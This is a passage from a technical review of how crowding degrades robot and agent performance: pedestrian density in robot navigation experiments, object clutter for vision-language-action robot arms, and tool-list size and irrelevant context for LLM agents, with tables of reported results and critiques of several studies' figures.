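| Above 0.8 | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| All runs | 80 of 126 (63%) | 25 of 89 (28%) | 21 of 108 (19%) |

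Overall, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its runs, 3.3 times the rate of the full cooperative planner. But it was also tested in denser crowds, with only 24% of its runs in the sparsest group, compared with 43% for the full cooperative planner. If the full cooperative planner had been tested in the same mix of densities and failed at the rates in the table, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, and the ratio would have been about 2. The same adjustment gives about 42% for the basic cooperative planner, still well below 63%, so a simple model of cooperation improved safety more than detailed predictions without one.

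Trautman and colleagues also report that the full cooperative planner performed comparably with human drivers in crowds near 1 person per square metre. This comparison is of travel time in completed runs, and it pools all runs at densities from 0.6 to 1.0 because there were so few. Above 0.8, the operator stopped all five of the planner's runs. The six people who drove the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density, though they too found it extremely difficult above 0.8. Trautman and colleagues defined all 85 human-driven runs as safe, so their data can't be used to compare the drivers' safety with the planner's.

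The often-quoted limit of 0.55 people per square metre comes from a much simpler reactive planner that could only drive the robot straight towards the goal. It looked half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop, and chose the highest speed with an acceptable risk of collision. None of its 80 runs was unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square metre the robot stood still until the crowd thinned. A robot that could steer around people might have kept going.

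The true densities may have been higher than those in the table. Trautman and colleagues scaled the figures so that 1 person per square metre meant a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd, but a square metre each would leave most people some room. The thesis also describes what appears to be the same camera image both as nearing 1 person per square metre and as 20 people in 10 square metres, which would be 2 per square metre.

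Diners also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. An early version, with a camera on a pole and a laptop on its back, was almost invisible in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The team built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. When the cooperative planner found no way forward, the robot kept turning on the spot to look for one, whereas the reactive planner left it motionless. This visible movement may explain some of the cooperative planner's advantage. Trautman, who had developed the cooperative planners, operated the robot and knew which planner was running when he decided whether to press the stop button.

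### Street markets in Lausanne

In a later field study, crowd density mainly caused delays. Paez-Granados, He and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation*, ran about 110 trials at a farmers' market and a Christmas market in Lausanne. Their robot, Qolo, carries a standing person with impaired legs. It is designed to limit the force when it bumps into someone and then slide past.

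In 48 successful runs, the rider chose the direction and the robot handled obstacle avoidance. In the sparsest group of runs, which averaged 0.08 people per square metre within 2.5 metres of the robot, trips took about three times as long as on an empty street. In the densest group, which averaged 0.26, they took about five times as long. There was contact with a pedestrian in three runs at medium density and in none at high density.

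The high-density group had no contacts, but its 13 runs are too few to show that the densest crowds were safest. A true contact rate of up to about 20% per run could have produced the same result. The crowds also moved differently. At the Christmas market, many people walked in the same stream, while at the farmers' market they came from six streets and crossed in different directions. Paez-Granados and colleagues found crowds moving in mixed directions harder for the controller. The comparison also includes only successful runs, so it can't show how often density kept the robot from arriving.

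### How much does it help when people make way?

In *Crowd against the machine*, Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021) sent a robot 40 metres along a simulated corridor with 50 to 350 pedestrians, or 0.1 to 0.7 per square metre. At the lowest density, the pedestrians avoided even a robot that drove straight ahead, ignoring them. If a robot has no collisions in a sparse crowd, the reason may therefore be the pedestrians' behaviour more than the robot's. Researchers can stop pedestrians from making way in a simulation, which is hard to do with real people.

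In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the average probability that simulated pedestrians would respond to a robot they could see. One method they tested was ORCA, a standard rule under which both parties share the work of avoiding each other. Among 20 pedestrians, ORCA succeeded in 97% of runs when the average probability of a response was 70%, 91% when it was 50%, 78% when it was 30% and 69% when nobody responded. The failure rate therefore rose from 3% to 31% with no change in crowd size.

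ORCA succeeded in 93% of runs with 10 pedestrians who never made way for the robot, a lower rate than with 20 who usually did. Ranking the two crowds by number of people, or even by density, would wrongly suggest that the crowd of 20 was harder.

H2INT, the team's own method, depended far less on cooperation. It is a neural network that learned by trial and error in crowds that became less and less responsive. It receives only people's positions relative to the robot and must infer their behavior from how those positions change. Among 20 pedestrians, its success rate stayed between 94% and 99% however responsive they were.

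The team then varied the crowd size, with pedestrians who never yielded to the robot. Each cell below gives the percentages of runs that ended in success, collision and timeout, out of 500 runs per setting. ORCA and social force follow fixed rules, and the other methods are learned.

| Method | 10 pedestrians | 20 pedestrians | 30 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 93 / 7 / 0 | 69 / 30 / 1 | 43 / 49 / 8 |
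| Social force | 60 / 40 / 0 | 27 / 72 / 1 | 12 / 85 / 3 |
| CADRL | 85 / 10 / 5 | 61 / 28 / 11 | 35 / 50 / 15 |
| SARL | 93 / 7 / 0 | 53 / 46 / 1 | 45 / 51 / 4 |
| DS-RNN | 89 / 11 / 0 | 81 / 18 / 1 | 45 / 52 / 3 |
| AIG-GST | 95 / 5 / 0 | 89 / 11 / 0 | 70 / 28 / 2 |
| H2INT | 98 / 2 / 0 | 95 / 5 / 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 |

In the same crowd of 30, success ranged from 12% to 88% depending on the method. Any density limit drawn from these results would therefore apply only to a particular robot and its software.

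All seven methods declined faster than they would have if each pedestrian added the same risk. ORCA would then have fallen from 93% with 10 pedestrians to 80% with 30, and H2INT from 98% to 94%. They actually fell to 43% and 88%. The layout probably contributes, because the pedestrians start around a circle and cross to the opposite side, so in a bigger crowd more people meet near the centre, with less room for each encounter.

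DS-RNN's results with 20 unresponsive pedestrians exactly match those Shen and colleagues give for 20 pedestrians who responded half the time. One of the two sets is probably a copying error. Shen and colleagues also don't give the arena's size, so readers can't convert the headcounts into people per square metre. Their test on a real robot in an exhibition hall showed that H2INT can run on real sensors, but they didn't measure its success rate there.

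### A gradual decline, up to a point

In *EvoPlan*, a robot ran the same five delivery missions in a simulated factory with anywhere from 0 to 50 pedestrians, a maximum density of only 0.041 per square metre. Collisions began above about 0.016 pedestrians per square metre, or roughly 20 pedestrians. Above that density, the robot also came much closer to people, with its closest approach dropping to less than 45 centimetres. With 50 pedestrians, it averaged 2.5 collisions per run.

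The robot did not fail abruptly at any density. Its intrusions into people's personal space increased steadily as the crowd grew, and even among 50 pedestrians it spent less than 2% of its time within 45 centimetres of anyone. Some larger crowds produced fewer collisions than smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to the routes pedestrians happened to take at each setting. They conclude that the system degrades gracefully, which is a fair description of the clearance curves, but a delivery robot that hits people two or three times per trip has failed.

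The average density over the whole floor also hides local crowding. In separate runs of the five missions with only 9 to 15 pedestrians, four missions had no collisions. In the fifth, the robot met a tight cluster of people, couldn't find an acceptable new route in time and hit someone. That mission took 480 seconds, about twice as long as the slowest of the others.

### Why the thresholds disagree

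The main differences between the experiments are as follows.

| Experiment | Do people make way? | How it measures the crowd | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech cafeteria | Yes, if they notice the robot | People per square metre, averaged over the run | Reactive planner stalls above 0.55, and all three steering planners are mostly unsafe above 0.8 |
| Lausanne markets | Yes | People per square metre near the robot | Trips take five times as long at an average of 0.26 |
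| Simulated corridor | In some scenarios | People per square metre in the whole corridor | Pedestrians avoid any robot at 0.1 |
| H2INT simulation | Never, when crowd size varies | Headcount | 12% to 88% success among 30 people |
| EvoPlan simulation | Not specified | People per square metre on the whole floor | Clearance drops sharply past 0.016 |

Much of the gap between the cafeteria and the EvoPlan factory comes from different definitions of failure. The factory figure of 0.016 is the density at which the robot could no longer stay 1.2 metres from everyone. A circle of that radius covers about 4.5 square metres, so in a cafeteria with 0.8 people per square metre it would contain three or four people on average. By the factory's standard, the cafeteria robot would have been failing almost constantly, even on runs its operator considered safe.

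Trip length accounts for some of the rest. The independent-encounter model counts everyone within a metre of the robot's path, so a six-metre crossing of the cafeteria covers 12 square metres. At 0.55 people per square metre, that area holds about seven people. The factory missions averaged 64 metres, so at 0.041 people per square metre the same calculation gives about five. The number of people in the way is similar, even though the cafeteria is 13 times as dense. The longer trips also give more people time to walk into the robot's path.

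Results also depend on where and when researchers measure density. In the densest Lausanne group, density within 2.5 metres of the robot averaged 0.26 people per square metre but typically peaked at 0.78. A threshold based on peaks would therefore be three times as high as one based on averages for the same trips.

### Collision, delay or freezing?

How a robot fails depends largely on what it does when it finds no safe path. In the cafeteria, the reactive planner waited, so its failures were delays. The non-cooperative planner tried to creep along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough, so the operator had to step in. Trautman and colleagues regard this wall-hugging as a form of the freezing robot problem, even though the robot kept moving. The factory robot squeezed past people and sometimes hit them. In the H2INT tests with 30 pedestrians, collisions outnumbered timeouts for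 every method, although 15% of CADRL's runs timed out.

A study that records only one of these outcomes can make a poor robot look good. The cafeteria's reactive planner had a perfect safety record. The non-cooperative planner had respectable travel times in the runs it completed, because it mostly finished when the crowd happened to leave an opening. Waiting also distorts the density figures, since a run's average density fell the longer the reactive planner waited for a dense crowd to thin.

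A slower trip is not always safer, either. In the simulated corridor, Grzeskowiak and colleagues tested the dynamic window method, which inspired the cafeteria's reactive planner. Their version treated people as stationary. It collided 0.61 times per second across all scenarios, almost the same rate as the robot that ignored everyone (0.62), but its trips took longer, so it had the most collisions in total. A method that predicted how people would move halved the rate, to 0.31. The cafeteria robot could wait more safely because it moved at less than a third of the simulated robot's top speed and predicted people's movements half a second ahead.

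## How much do surrounding objects hurt robot arms?

Objects on a table don't move out of a robot's way as pedestrians do, and some look like the one it has to fetch. In tests of robot arms, clutter has reduced success rates by anywhere from almost nothing to more than nine-tenths. Much of the difference depends on whether the robot can tell which object the instruction refers to and whether it was trained with other objects around.

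### How a robot arm picks up an object

Vision-language-action models controlled most of the arms in these tests. Such a model usually starts as a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web to connect pictures with words. Developers then train it on recorded demonstrations to output movements. In the setup that Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, used, fetching a ketchup bottle works like this:

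1. One camera looks over the arm's shoulder and another sits on its wrist.
2. The model receives both images, the arm's joint angles and an instruction to put the ketchup in the bin.
3. It outputs a short series of movements for the joints and the gripper.
4. The arm carries out the first ten movements, which takes about a second, and the model looks again.

The model never has to specify which object it is reaching for, so nothing in the loop detects the mistake if the arm moves smoothly towards the mustard.

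Picking the wrong target is one of four ways clutter can make a robot arm fail. *InstructMove* (2026) reports 18 such failures by a model called π0.5. In 15 of them, the object the arm lifted shared an obvious feature with the target, such as its colour or shape. In one case, the arm went for a yellow lotion bottle when the target was a yellow lemon.

Clutter can also hide the target. *CLARO* (2026) tested a simple grasping program on 200 scenes and found that it succeeded less than 5% of the time when other objects hid 60% of the target. At that point, a robot has to move things out of the way first. Clutter can block the gripper too, for example when a tall bottle stands too close to a short can. Even when an arm fetches the right object, it may knock over others on the way.

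### Success before and after clutter

Rasouli and colleagues tested six standard tasks, such as lifting a Coke can or stacking a cube, in 6,000 simulated scenes with up to 12 distractors. They left some space around each target, discarded scenes in which clutter hid more than half the target, and excluded distractors that would have made the instruction ambiguous. A good robot should therefore have been able to do every task without rearranging the distractors. The table shows the three models they tested on all six tasks.

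| Model | Success without added clutter | Success in clutter | Points lost | Relative drop | Success in clutter without touching a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 71% | 47% | 24 | 34% | 9% |
| CogACT | 74% | 48% | 26 | 35% | 10% |
| SpatialVLA | 59% | 24% | 35 | 59% | 8% |

Rasouli and colleagues write that clutter lowered performance "by as much as 34%". The words "as much as" fit only SpatialVLA's drop of 34.7 percentage points. π0 had a relative drop of 34%, but SpatialVLA's relative drop was larger, at 59%.

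If any contact with a distractor counts as a failure, all three models succeed only about 10% of the time. Four-fifths of π0's otherwise successful runs involved touching something it should have avoided. But the no-contact rule treats brushing against a box the same as sweeping a glass off the table.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from an overlapping team, uses a milder rule. It counts a collision only if the arm moves another object by more than a centimetre, tilts or turns it by more than about six degrees, or keeps pushing on furniture with more than 10 newtons of force. In its tests, π0 again succeeded in 47% of cluttered scenes, and 33% of its runs were both successful and collision-free. The milder rule probably explains only part of the gap between 9% and 33%, because the tasks differed and the robots had trained on demonstrations that steered around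 obstacles.

Even under the milder rule, clutter harmed safety more than task success. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 70% of clean scenes and 61% of cluttered ones, while its collision-free success rate fell from 66% to 48%. The share of runs with a collision rose from 12% to 32%. Nearly all the extra collisions were with loose objects, since contact with furniture hardly changed.

Most of the drop in success came from the first few objects. With six distractors, the smallest number Li and colleagues tested, π0.5's collision-free success fell to about 50%. If each object had added the same risk, success would have fallen to about 33% with 15 distractors, but it averaged 48% across tests with 6 to 15. Rasouli and colleagues found a similar levelling off after about five distractors. However, the models in *RoboPRO* had trained in scenes with either no distractors or 6 to 15, so every cluttered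 test used a number of objects they had seen in training, which may have reduced the effect of adding more.

### The dual-view clutter score

Rasouli and colleagues wanted a single number for a scene's clutter that accounts for both how the objects look and where they are. They started from feature congestion, an idea from research on human vision that a target has to be more unusual to stand out in a scene that already has many colours and angles.

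The team added the view from above because the robot's own view can miss objects hidden behind others and shows little of how much room the arm has. They sorted the scenes into eight bands by the combined score. The success rates of π0 and CogACT fell across the lowest bands, stayed fairly steady in the middle and fell again at the top, while SpatialVLA's was lowest about halfway. In tests on a real arm, success also tended to fall as the score rose.

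The score doesn't depend on the instruction. A table with a spoon, a screwdriver and an apple gets the same score whichever one the robot has to fetch, even though the robot is much more likely to mistake the screwdriver for the spoon than for the apple. Background patterns also raise the score. The simulated scenes scored higher than the real ones partly because their backgrounds had more texture, so a score that predicts failures in one setting may not predict them in another.

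### Does practice in clutter help?

For the real-world tests, Rasouli and colleagues fine-tuned π0 (trained it further) on 42 of their own demonstrations for each of four skills, all without distractors. They tested it in 216 scenes with up to 16 distractors, then added 45 cluttered demonstrations per skill to its training and tested it again.

With the extra training, success rose from 47% to 65%, and success without collisions rose from 33% to 48%. Failures fell by about a third overall. Collisions fell from 38% of runs to 27%, but failed grasps fell only from 29% to 23%. The second version also had more than twice as many demonstrations, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice of any kind.

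Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training π0.5 on three sets of 8,000 demonstrations each. They tested the resulting models on 12 medium-difficulty tasks.

| Training scenes | Success in clean scenes | Success in clutter | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 71% | 24% | 67% |
| Half clean, half cluttered | 78% | 50% | 36% |
| Cluttered only | 67% | 55% | 17% |

Replacing half of the clean demonstrations with cluttered ones doubled success in clutter without hurting performance in clean scenes. Much of the apparent effect of clutter therefore comes from a lack of training in it, as may also be true for the navigation system that had never trained among pedestrians. But even the robot trained only in clutter did worse there than in clean scenes, and only 38% of its cluttered runs succeeded without a collision. Doubling the mixed set to 16,000 demonstrations raised success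 by only about one percentage point.

### Choosing the wrong object

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) investigated which kind of mistake clutter causes. Five models had to pick up a target with household objects gathered around it in 1,000 simulated scenes, without any training in these scenes. The best model succeeded only 18% of the time. With five or more distractors close to the target, each model succeeded less than half as often as with none.

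The team then labelled 611 runs from three of the models. The robot picked up the target in 15% of them, touched nothing in 29%, failed to grasp the target in 26%, went for the wrong object in 26%, and hit an obstacle on the way to the target in 4%. Wrong choices increased sharply when more than one distractor was close to the target, and this increase accounted for almost all of the fall in success. Some wrong choices may have been accidents, because touching another object was enough for a run to be labelled that way.

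Guru and colleagues also tested TiPToP, which pairs a vision-language model with a separate motion planner. It succeeded nearly twice as often as the best of the five models, but its success rate also fell significantly in clutter.

Using several models as backups for one another would help less than their separate success rates suggest. Three of the models all succeeded in 38 of the 1,000 scenes, compared with the five or so expected if they failed independently, or six at most. In the results from Rasouli and colleagues, too, at least one of the three main models succeeded in about 67% of scenes, compared with the 79% expected if they failed independently. Guru and colleagues suspect that shared training data is the cause. All five of their models had trained on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and only about 17% of a sample of 396 demonstrations had four or more objects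 near the target.

Vo and colleagues showed how training can teach a robot to ignore the instruction. They trained four existing models on 2,000 demonstrations recorded with a real arm. Each demonstration had a single grocery item on the table, so a robot could copy it perfectly by picking up whatever was there. When the researchers put out one item and asked for another, π0, π0.5 and a variant called π0-FAST often picked up the item on the table anyway, in many cases more than 75% of the time.

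With no distractors, all four models succeeded at least 80% of the time, but with seven, they succeeded less than 10% of the time. A robot that grasps well but ignores the instruction would do about as well, because it would pick the right one of eight objects an eighth of the time. With four distractors, though, such a robot should succeed in at least 16% of runs, and π0 succeeded in only 5%. Clutter must have disrupted π0's movements as well as its choice of target.

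Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, found a similar combination in the small model SmolVLA. When objects could be anywhere on the table, it grasped the right one in 15% of runs with a single object and in about 2% with two to five. They attribute the drop to having to choose between objects. But the share of runs in which it grasped any object also fell, from 24% with one object to 4% with two.

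Another of their tests isolates the choice of object more clearly. During training, each of five objects appeared in only three of five areas of the table. SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of runs when objects were in their usual areas. When they were in new areas, it never succeeded, although it still grasped something in 31% of runs. It had apparently learned where each object tended to be instead of what the object's name meant.

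### Removing distractors from the robot's view

Vo and colleagues built OBEYED-VLA, which removes irrelevant objects from camera images before the images reach the control model. One program outlines every object. A vision-language model then uses the instruction to select the relevant ones, and the system blanks out everything else. It also replaces colours and textures with a map of estimated distances, so the control model has to rely on shape.

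When this system processed its camera images first, π0, still trained only on single objects, succeeded in 94% of runs with no distractors, 93% with one, 85% with four and 79% with seven. In the test with four distractors, a basic version that only blanked out irrelevant objects raised success from 5% to 71%. Using the selection from the first camera to find the same objects in the wrist camera's image raised it to 83%, and adding the distance map raised it to 85%.

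The distractors were still on the table, so π0's collapse must have come mainly from its visual input and less from physical obstruction. That may not hold when objects stand directly in the arm's path, as they did in *RoboPRO*. Most of the remaining failures were clumsy grasps, and a few happened because one object hid another and the system outlined them as one. After some optimisation, the extra processing made each run about 13% longer.

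### Do familiar distractors exaggerate the effect?

In the main test by Vo and colleagues, the robot had practised picking up each distractor 250 times, which might have made it more likely to reach for them than for ordinary clutter. When the target and four distractors were all new to the robot, π0 succeeded in 11% of runs, compared with 5% when all were familiar. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on familiar distractors. But the new target may have made the task harder and hidden some of the benefit of unfamiliar distractors. A better test would keep a familiar target and change only the objects around it.

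The distractors in *RoboPRO* were never targets, but they still cut the success rate of the robot trained only in clean scenes by two-thirds. For robots trained in both clean and cluttered scenes, replacing the usual obstacles with unseen ones made almost no difference. Distractors that a robot has learned as targets may make the decline steeper, but a large decline can happen without them.

Similarity to the target probably matters more, as it does for LLM agents choosing among similar tools. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) surrounded a spoon with 18 objects that resembled it or had a similar use, such as forks and spatulas. π0 put the spoon on a towel in 43% of runs, and in 77.5% when the researchers digitally erased the distractors from its camera image. Four distractors of the same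 kind as the target lowered success from 85% to 57% when the researchers called the target the "spoon with green handle" in the instruction, but only from 86% to 75% when they called it the "green spoon".

Extra copies of the target can be just as harmful. In *LENS* (2026), they lowered π0.5's success rate from 85% to 50%, and removing irrelevant objects from the model's view raised it to 69%.

Other clutter can be almost harmless. In *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026), a robot hand that had learned from human demonstrations succeeded in 81.7% of attempts with one object on the table and 80.0% with four. Song and colleagues found that a moderate number of distractors slightly improved success at putting a carrot on a plate. They suggest that the models had trained mostly in scenes full of objects, so a nearly empty table may have been less familiar.

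## Do LLM agents choose worse when they see more tools?

In tests from 2025, long tool lists reduced some LLM agents' accuracy to almost zero. At least two newer models do about as well with more than 300 tools in view as with only the ones they need. But similar tools and irrelevant text can still cause failures, and so can hiding a tool that the agent turns out to need.

### How an agent sees its tools

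The software around a language model describes each tool in text and puts the descriptions in the model's context. The entry for a calendar tool might contain:

- **Name:** create_event
- **Description:** adds an event to the user's calendar
- **Parameters:** title (text), start (date and time), guests (list of email addresses)

To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each parameter in a fixed format. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model can pick the wrong tool, fill in the wrong values or write a call that the software can't read.

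Agents now get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI systems to outside services. A developer bundles related tools into an MCP server, and users can connect their agents to as many servers as they like.

Tool descriptions vary a lot in length. The 315 tools in *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took up about 30,000 tokens, or fewer than 100 per tool. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), 120 tools for managing cloud networks took up more than 166,000 tokens for some models, or nearly 1,400 per tool. The software usually resends the whole list with each model call. A typical *ComplexMCP* task needed 12 calls, so the tool list alone came to about 360,000 tokens.

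### How a longer list can hurt

Similar tools make it harder for agents to choose the right one, as in *Mem2ActBench*, but unrelated tools may be harmless. In *SPRING-5* (2026), agents spent about 13 times as much as necessary to use a tool with faulty documentation, whether it was their only tool or appeared alongside nine deliberately different ones.

*EarthVerse* (2026) gave an agent the same earth-science tasks with either 6 general tools or a catalogue of 170. With the full catalogue, the agent scored 9.8 points lower and used 19% more tokens, but its score didn't fall steadily as the catalogue grew. The paper attributes the loss to tools that offer nearly the same analysis with different assumptions, for example about units. An agent that forgets why it picked one of these tools may combine that tool's output with results that aren't comparable.

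A long list also uses up context, even if none of the tools are alike. In the cloud study, as tool descriptions filled more of the context, the share of requests where the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), a Qwen agent could not run with 2,000 tools because their descriptions exceeded its context limit.

Finally, tools that work well separately can interfere with each other. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gives the example of an agent that can reach GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through a web browser, a command line or an MCP server. If the agent switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. Logging in through one route doesn't log it in through the others. The agent may then spend many steps on a problem it wouldn't have had with a single route.

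Microsoft examined 1,470 real servers to see how often they create the conditions for such problems. *Tool-space Interference*, by Easterbrook and Payne, dates this work to the summer of 2025. Most servers offered four tools or fewer. The largest offered 256, and the next ten offered more than 100 each. Connecting two popular servers, GitHub's (91 tools) and one for controlling a browser (29 tools), would have given a user 120 tools. OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools at a time and recommended fewer than 20.

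The survey also found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The most common name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. Some agent software stops with an error when two names clash, and some adds a prefix to distinguish them. But a prefix doesn't help an agent decide between "web_search", "search_web" and "google_search". Microsoft counted these overlaps but did not measure how many tasks fail because of them.

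### Changing only the number of tools

Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, took 858 requests with known correct tool calls and added randomly chosen tools until the list reached a set length. The shortest lists had about 49 tools and the longest about 741. The researchers also moved the right tool from near the start of the list to near the end. On the simplest requests, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94% in its best condition and 76% in its worst. Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 93% to 22%, and Mistral-large from 94% to zero. (The percentage drops that the paper prints beside these accuracies don't match them, so the accuracies are safer to quote.)

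With the longest tool lists, Mistral-large often stopped calling tools. When it had to find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15, it wrote out more than 120 subtractions instead of using the tool for it.

Competition between tools may explain part of the decline, because the collection includes some near-duplicates. But length alone can cause a similar decline. In a separate test, Kate and colleagues asked models questions about the result of a single tool call. When the result was lengthened from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, Mistral-large's accuracy fell from 72% to 6% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 74% to 35%. GPT-4o, which also handled long tool lists best, fell only from 69% to 64%.

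The results in *RAG-MCP* (2025) are harder to interpret. Gan and Sun report that a Qwen model (qwen-max-0125) chose the right MCP server 13.62% of the time when it saw every description, and 43.13% when a search step showed it only the best match. They don't state how many servers were on the full list. Prompts containing that list averaged only 2,134 tokens, which would leave room for about 10 to 20 servers at 100 to 200 tokens per description. Both percentages supposedly come from 20 trials, but 20 trials can only produce multiples of 5%, so each must be an average over something the paper doesn't specify.

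Gan and Sun also ran a stress test with 1 to 11,100 servers. Success was above 90% with fewer than about 30 servers, inconsistent from there up to 70, and rare beyond about 100. They describe the test in one place as showing the model every server and in another as testing their search step, so it isn't clear whether the model or the search step failed.

These models are now well out of date, and some newer ones cope much better. Li and colleagues started with only the tools each task needed and added irrelevant ones until the agent saw more than 300. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 did about as well with the full list as without the extra tools, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got markedly worse. GPT-4o had been the most robust model in *LongFuncEval*, but there it made only one decision per request. In a longer task, a small risk of error at each choice adds up.

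Small models still struggle with long tool lists. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 68% with 15 tools to 51% with 120. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, however, the Qwen agent solved 9 of 10 tasks with 42 tools and again with 200, although with 200 it took more than twice as long on average and used nearly twice as many tokens. With only ten tasks, the test could easily have missed a small decline in accuracy.

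None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and newer benchmarks can't fill that gap if they test only one level of crowding. For example, *MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds ten unneeded servers, with more than 100 tools in total, to every task. This makes the test more realistic, but because every task gets the same number of extra servers, we can't tell from an agent's score how many of its failures the extra tools caused.

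### Why agents fail in ComplexMCP

Gemini 3 Flash, the best model Li and colleagues tested, completed 26 of their 47 tasks (55.3%), while three volunteers experienced with LLM agents completed an average of 44 (93.6%). The volunteers used the same 315 tools and documentation, typing their calls as terminal commands. Most of the gap probably has causes other than the number of tools.

About half the tools belong to seven simulated applications, including a messaging service, a shop and a stock-trading program. The agent's actions in these applications have lasting effects, and a tool often works only after another has been used. To send a message, an agent may first have to look up the recipient's ID, unblock the contact and obtain permission. The instructions don't name any tools. The hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools and over 60 calls. Tools also sometimes fail at random.

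An agent passes only if it makes every required change and no unwanted ones. Gemini 3 Flash made about 86% of the required changes on average, so many of its failed attempts were nearly complete. The strict rule makes sense here because a shopping agent that buys the right items and a few wrong ones hasn't done what the user wanted.

Li and colleagues identify three main causes of failure but don't say how much of the 38-point gap each one explains. They say the most pervasive is failing to check for hidden state. Agents assumed that nothing had been changed before they started, so they added an item to a shopping cart and checked out without looking at what was already in it. In one example, the agent also bought a banana that was already in the cart.

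The second cause was that agents gave up after recoverable tool errors. This was especially common with GPT-5.1, which succeeded in only 19% of tasks. It averaged fewer than three valid tool calls per task, while Gemini 3 Flash and the volunteers averaged about ten.

Having too many tools was the third cause, but only for some models. Irrelevant tools barely affected Gemini 3 Flash, so they can't explain much of the gap between it and the volunteers. The lay summary of *ComplexMCP* leaves out this distinction and lists too many tools as one of three main weaknesses.

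Recovery can be even harder with real tools than with the simulated ones. MCP has a flag for failed calls, but servers often don't set it. Microsoft used GPT-4.1 to check 5,983 results that lacked the flag, and it classified 59% of them as errors. This figure may be inflated because many servers needed a login that the survey's software didn't have. The error messages were often useless, such as "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs" from an academic search tool.

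### Irrelevant text

Search results, old conversations and documents can also crowd an agent's context. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 datasets with no added text, a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that an LLM had written to look relevant without helping. Two of the datasets measure tool use in customer service, and the table shows percentage scores on the one where the agent works for a shop.

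| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68 | 57 | 32 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 36 | 36 | 26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54 | 43 | 42 | 24 |

A random document had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a random chat lowered its score by almost half, perhaps because an old chat looks like part of the conversation with the customer. On the other customer-service dataset, in which the agent works for an airline, the model's score fell far less, from 52% to between 40% and 44%.

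The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 80%, comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters and depends on how Lee and colleagues averaged its 11 scores. They used a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down, and this model's score on the shop tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores drops by about 45%.

When Lee and colleagues gave models a search function and a calculator, the models did better on clean inputs but worse on noisy ones. They suggest that agents trust whatever is in their context too much, and that a wrong idea from one step then carries over to the next.

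Telling a small model (Qwen3-4B) to ignore irrelevant text made little difference. With look-alike passages, its combined score was 24.6 without the instruction and 25.0 with it. Training by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the useful information in the text raised it to 33.4.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Tools All We Need?* that for some tasks, using tools reduces accuracy more than irrelevant text does. They gave models maths word problems, with and without distracting details, to solve either by reasoning alone or with a calculator. GPT-4.1-mini solved 93% of the clean problems and 89% to 91% of the cluttered ones by reasoning alone. It solved 75% of the clean problems and 76% to 78% of the cluttered ones with the calculator. Using the calculator therefore lowered its accuracy on the clean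 problems by about 18 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues call this loss the "tool-use tax" and attribute most of it to the procedure for calling tools. To measure the procedure's effect separately, they replaced the calculator's answers with a useless placeholder. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 38 points lower than when it only had to write in the tool-calling format, and it regained 28 of those points when given real answers. But a broken calculator may confuse a model in ways that a working one doesn't, so the 38 points probably overstate the loss from the procedure, though this doesn't affect the total loss.

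The penalty was much smaller on questions that required combining facts from several passages, at 0.6 to 2.5 points across three models. Where it is large, experiments that start with 15 or 50 tools will miss it, because it already lowers the agent's score on the shortest list.

### Does showing fewer tools help?

A common remedy is to search the tool descriptions first and show the agent only a shortlist. The right tool may be missing if the shortlist is too short, but making it too long may lead the agent to pick a wrong one. Developers can also divide the tools among several agents, but then the agents have to coordinate.

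Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured both kinds of failure on 120 requests, each with one correct tool among 370. A keyword search ranked the tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose one from a shortlist of the top-ranked tools. In the adaptive version, a small program went down the ranking one tool at a time and decided when to stop.

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Claude picks it if it is there | Right tool chosen overall |
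|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average (adaptive) | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

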